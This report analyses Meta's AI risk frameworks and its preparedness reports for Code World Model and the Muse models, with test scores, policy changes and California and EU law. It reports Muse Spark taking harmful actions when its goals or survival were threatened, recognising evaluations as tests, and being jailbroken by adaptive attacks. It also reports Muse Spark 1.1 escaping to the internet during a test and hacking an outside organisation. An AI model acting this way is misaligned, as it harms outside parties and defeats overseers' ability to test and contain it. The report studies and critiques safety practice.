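Code World Model is an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code. Its technical paper, *CWM* (2025), states that test results put the model within the Framework's "moderate" threshold, something Meta never stated about Llama 4. The details are in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which gives the results of testing the model for catastrophic risks. The current copy is dated 11 May 2026, but the October 2025 paper already refers readers to the report, so an earlier version probably came out with the model. The report appears to be Meta's first public account of applying the Framework to a particular model.

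Meta tested for four of the Framework's six catastrophic outcomes, leaving out large-scale scams and new kinds of biological weapon. The cyber tests included the 40 public hacking challenges in Cybench, ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, and 12 private tasks in which the model had to write a working exploit. The model had ten 15-minute attempts at each task and passed if any attempt succeeded. For biology, Meta used public and private tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, some of which it developed with outside experts. The only dedicated chemistry test was a set of multiple-choice questions.

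Meta ran the same tests on three open-weight models: Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Test | Human experts | Llama 4 Maverick | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges solved | Not given | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Hack The Box machines fully compromised | Not given | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Private exploit tasks solved | Not given | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 33.0% | 41.8% | 32.7% |
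| Knowledge of human pathogens | 31.0% | 39.4% | 31.2% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.0% | 27.3% | 23.8% |

Code World Model generally did about as well as the other three models or worse. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk from models already in circulation, rated it moderate risk and published the weights. That covers all five parts of the test for a public report. Meta also listed the weaknesses of its tests and said it had left out early results on power-seeking because the research was too immature to interpret.

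Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. This gap matters for an open-weight model, and OpenAI had explored the question for gpt-oss. Meta also based its conclusion entirely on comparison with other models. It used Llama 4, which it had released without a published assessment, as part of the evidence that the next model was safe to release. Zach Stein-Perlman had pointed out this loophole in the Framework.

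The report also weakens two defences of Meta's silence about Llama 4. If Llama 4 was not advanced enough to need a report, neither was Code World Model, which scored lower than Maverick on most of the biology tests, although many of the gaps were within the margin of error. And Meta has now published biological test scores for Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, so scores of this kind were evidently not too dangerous to release. (Maverick beat the human experts on all three tests in the table, but only the molecular biology result was clearly outside the margin of error.)

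### The framework that replaced the 2025 policy

On 7 April 2026 Meta rewrote its policy and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it published the next day with the launch of Muse Spark.

| | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main standard for the upper tiers | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario | "Substantially contribute to" one |
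| High tier | Do not release | Release only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical tier | Stop development | Continue only with safeguards that bring the risk down |
| Frontier AI | Models that exceed the most advanced ones | Models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's own or the most advanced models, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Publication | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

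Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot regain that ability. Meta tests for two ways this could begin: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in use.

The new policy is stricter in some respects and looser in others. A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it. That test is much easier to meet than being essential to the outcome, so more models should reach the high tier. The rule for that tier has changed less than it seems, because the old one also let Meta release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate. The rule for the critical tier is looser, because Meta used to promise to stop development and may now continue if it judges its safeguards good enough.

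Meta also added some numerical limits, which the 2025 policy lacked, so outsiders can compare published scores with them. A model that solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, stays in the moderate tier for break-ins and software exploits. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, one example of an acceptable safeguard is safely handling at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of hazardous biology questions, and at least 40% when an attacker uses common jailbreaks.

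The wider definition of frontier AI would probably have covered Llama 4. Scout and Maverick were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but a model now qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing ones, and Meta called these two its most advanced models yet.

The biggest improvement is that Meta now commits to publishing its test results, safeguards, tiers and reasons for release "in a timely manner". Stelling and colleagues had given the 2025 Framework only 33% for transparency. Meta also commits to explaining any redactions as far as it safely can, and to updating its report on a model if that model is involved in a major incident or moves from closed to open release.

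The Seoul text requires Meta to explain the changes, but Meta did not do so properly. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's post accompanying the policy, gives the general reason that more capable and more autonomous models need stronger protections. This explains the new risk area but not why Meta dropped its promise to stop development. In the policy, Meta commits to justifying each update in the change log, but its entry for this update lists the changes without giving reasons.

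### The Muse Spark report

Meta launched Muse Spark in its Meta AI assistant on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and meets all five parts of the test. The report is dated 28 April, but Meta's launch-day post already presented it, and it is unclear whether an earlier version existed.

Meta reported that Muse Spark was in the high tier for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta and the company Faculty wrote 44 tasks based on the obstacles that normally stop an attacker, from making a chemical or biological agent to planning an attack without being caught. Meta gave these tasks to a version of the model without most of its safety training. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points.

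| Tasks | Muse Spark | Best open-weight comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta rated Muse Spark high even though an open-weight model that Meta did not name did almost as well. Meta could have reused its reasoning for Code World Model and argued that Muse Spark added little to what attackers already had. So the new standard seems to have made a practical difference.

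When Meta then tested the safeguards, the Meta AI assistant refused 98% of the harmful BioTIER prompts, and at least 92% under each of five standard jailbreaks, well above the limits in the new policy. Meta also monitors users for persistent attempts at misuse. It judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and approved the release. It did not describe every safeguard, because doing so would make them easier to defeat. The exceptions in Commitment VII should work this way, since readers know that something is missing and why.

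Those jailbreaks were fixed templates, but real attackers adapt. In a separate test of general harmful requests, an automated attacker that adjusted its approach over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test excluded the assistant's extra protections, so it probably overstates the danger to the public, but it shows that the model's own refusals are fairly easy to get around.

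Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate or lower. The model scored 43.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated hacking tasks but completed none of ten attacks that required it to move through several machines.

The loss of control rating, also moderate or lower, rests on weaker evidence. On a test of whether a model takes harmful actions when its goals or survival are threatened, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The new policy gives a rate of up to 50% as an example of an acceptable result for more capable models. Meta published that figure on the day it launched Muse Spark, and may well have known the model's score when it chose the limit.

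Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model the group had seen. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Meta investigated and found that this recognition had some effect on behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledged that behavioural tests could not rule out the possibility that a model was clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

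Other outsiders had smaller roles. Consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio helped with the weapons assessments, and an external team looked for jailbreaks. Meta's own staff also used PropensityBench, a safety test developed by academics and Scale AI, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Using an academic test is good practice, but the testing was not independent because Meta ran it.

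### Later Muse models

Meta has given the same overall verdict on each later model whose rating is known.

| Model | Date of report or card | Tier before safeguards | Tier after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | High | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | June 2026 | High | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | High | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |

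Muse Spark Contemplating uses several agents at once to work on harder problems. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that this did not change the model's tiers and that the existing safeguards were still adequate. Meta published an evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, again rating the loss of control risk moderate or lower.

Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet without authorisation during a cyber evaluation and hacked an outside organisation. Senator Blunt Rochester asked Mark Zuckerberg in a letter how Meta contains its models, how quickly it detects problems and who had authorised weaker guardrails for the test (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

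The incident shows how little the July rating covered, though it does not prove the rating wrong by Meta's own definitions. Meta's new policy leaves containment out of the loss of control tier because it lists a model breaking out of its containment as a threat that needs more research before it can be tested rigorously. A reader who saw "moderate or lower" for loss of control could easily have assumed that the rating covered containment. The incident also looks like the kind of event after which Meta had promised to update its report.

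It is unclear whether Meta published preparedness reports for Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. It released 1.3 on 2 September, the same day Axios published *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Under the new policy, an updated model needs its own report if its training used substantially more computation or it is materially more capable in a risk area. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called 1.3 the company's biggest jump in performance yet, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If the gains extended to hacking or biology, the policy would probably require a report. Meta held back the model's most intensive reasoning mode for safety testing, according to DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3*.

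The Next Web also reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 and had not decided about 1.3. Muse Spark's biological risk fell from high to moderate because of refusals and monitoring, but neither would restrain someone who had downloaded the weights. If 1.2 is also high-risk before safeguards, Meta would need a different argument for releasing it openly under the new policy.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced its most capable models on 12 October and linked to a model card. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and assessed the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. Meta said that a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon". Publishing the risk level at launch was better than what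 Meta did for Llama 4, but customers could use the model before they could read the full evidence.

In April, Meta postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons, partly because outside developers could not connect the model to their own tools. They can do this with Muse Wonder, which Meta sells through a programming interface, so the full report should include an assessment of this risk.

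### Has Meta classified Llama 4 since?

Meta did not assign Llama 4 a tier in either of the two reports that include Maverick's scores. The new policy allows Meta to reassess older models but does not require it to.

Maverick's scores in the Muse Spark report would make a moderate rating for Llama 4 plausible. Maverick got 26.1% on the virology test, compared with 49.7% for Muse Spark, and scored zero on three of five tasks that involved biological design software. But Meta measured these scores after releasing Llama 4, so they can't show what the company knew in April 2025. Meta also didn't report running Maverick on the 44 weapons tasks, which most directly supported Muse Spark's high rating.

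### What the law requires

California law now requires Meta to report some safety information. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and justify any material changes to it. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

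Several of Meta's new promises resemble these duties, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the summaries of internal risks for the authorities, so Meta may have written parts of the new policy to comply with the law. It is less clear whether the law required the Muse Spark report. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it could match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computation, but the total computation used for Muse Spark cannot be calculated from that claim. Even if the law did apply, it requires only summaries, and much of the report's detail goes beyond that.

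The EU AI Act has a lower threshold but requires less public disclosure. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ operations, have had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. They answer mainly to the EU's AI Office, and the Act does not require them to publish their test results. These duties also apply to openly released models, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as The Next Web pointed out.

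Meta's reporting on Code World Model was almost certainly voluntary. The first verdict came out before SB 53 took effect, and by the usual rule of thumb a model of that size would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. Llama 4 also came out before either set of duties applied, and the estimated training computation for Scout and Maverick is below both thresholds. Neither law would require a developer releasing the same models today to report publicly on their catastrophic risks.
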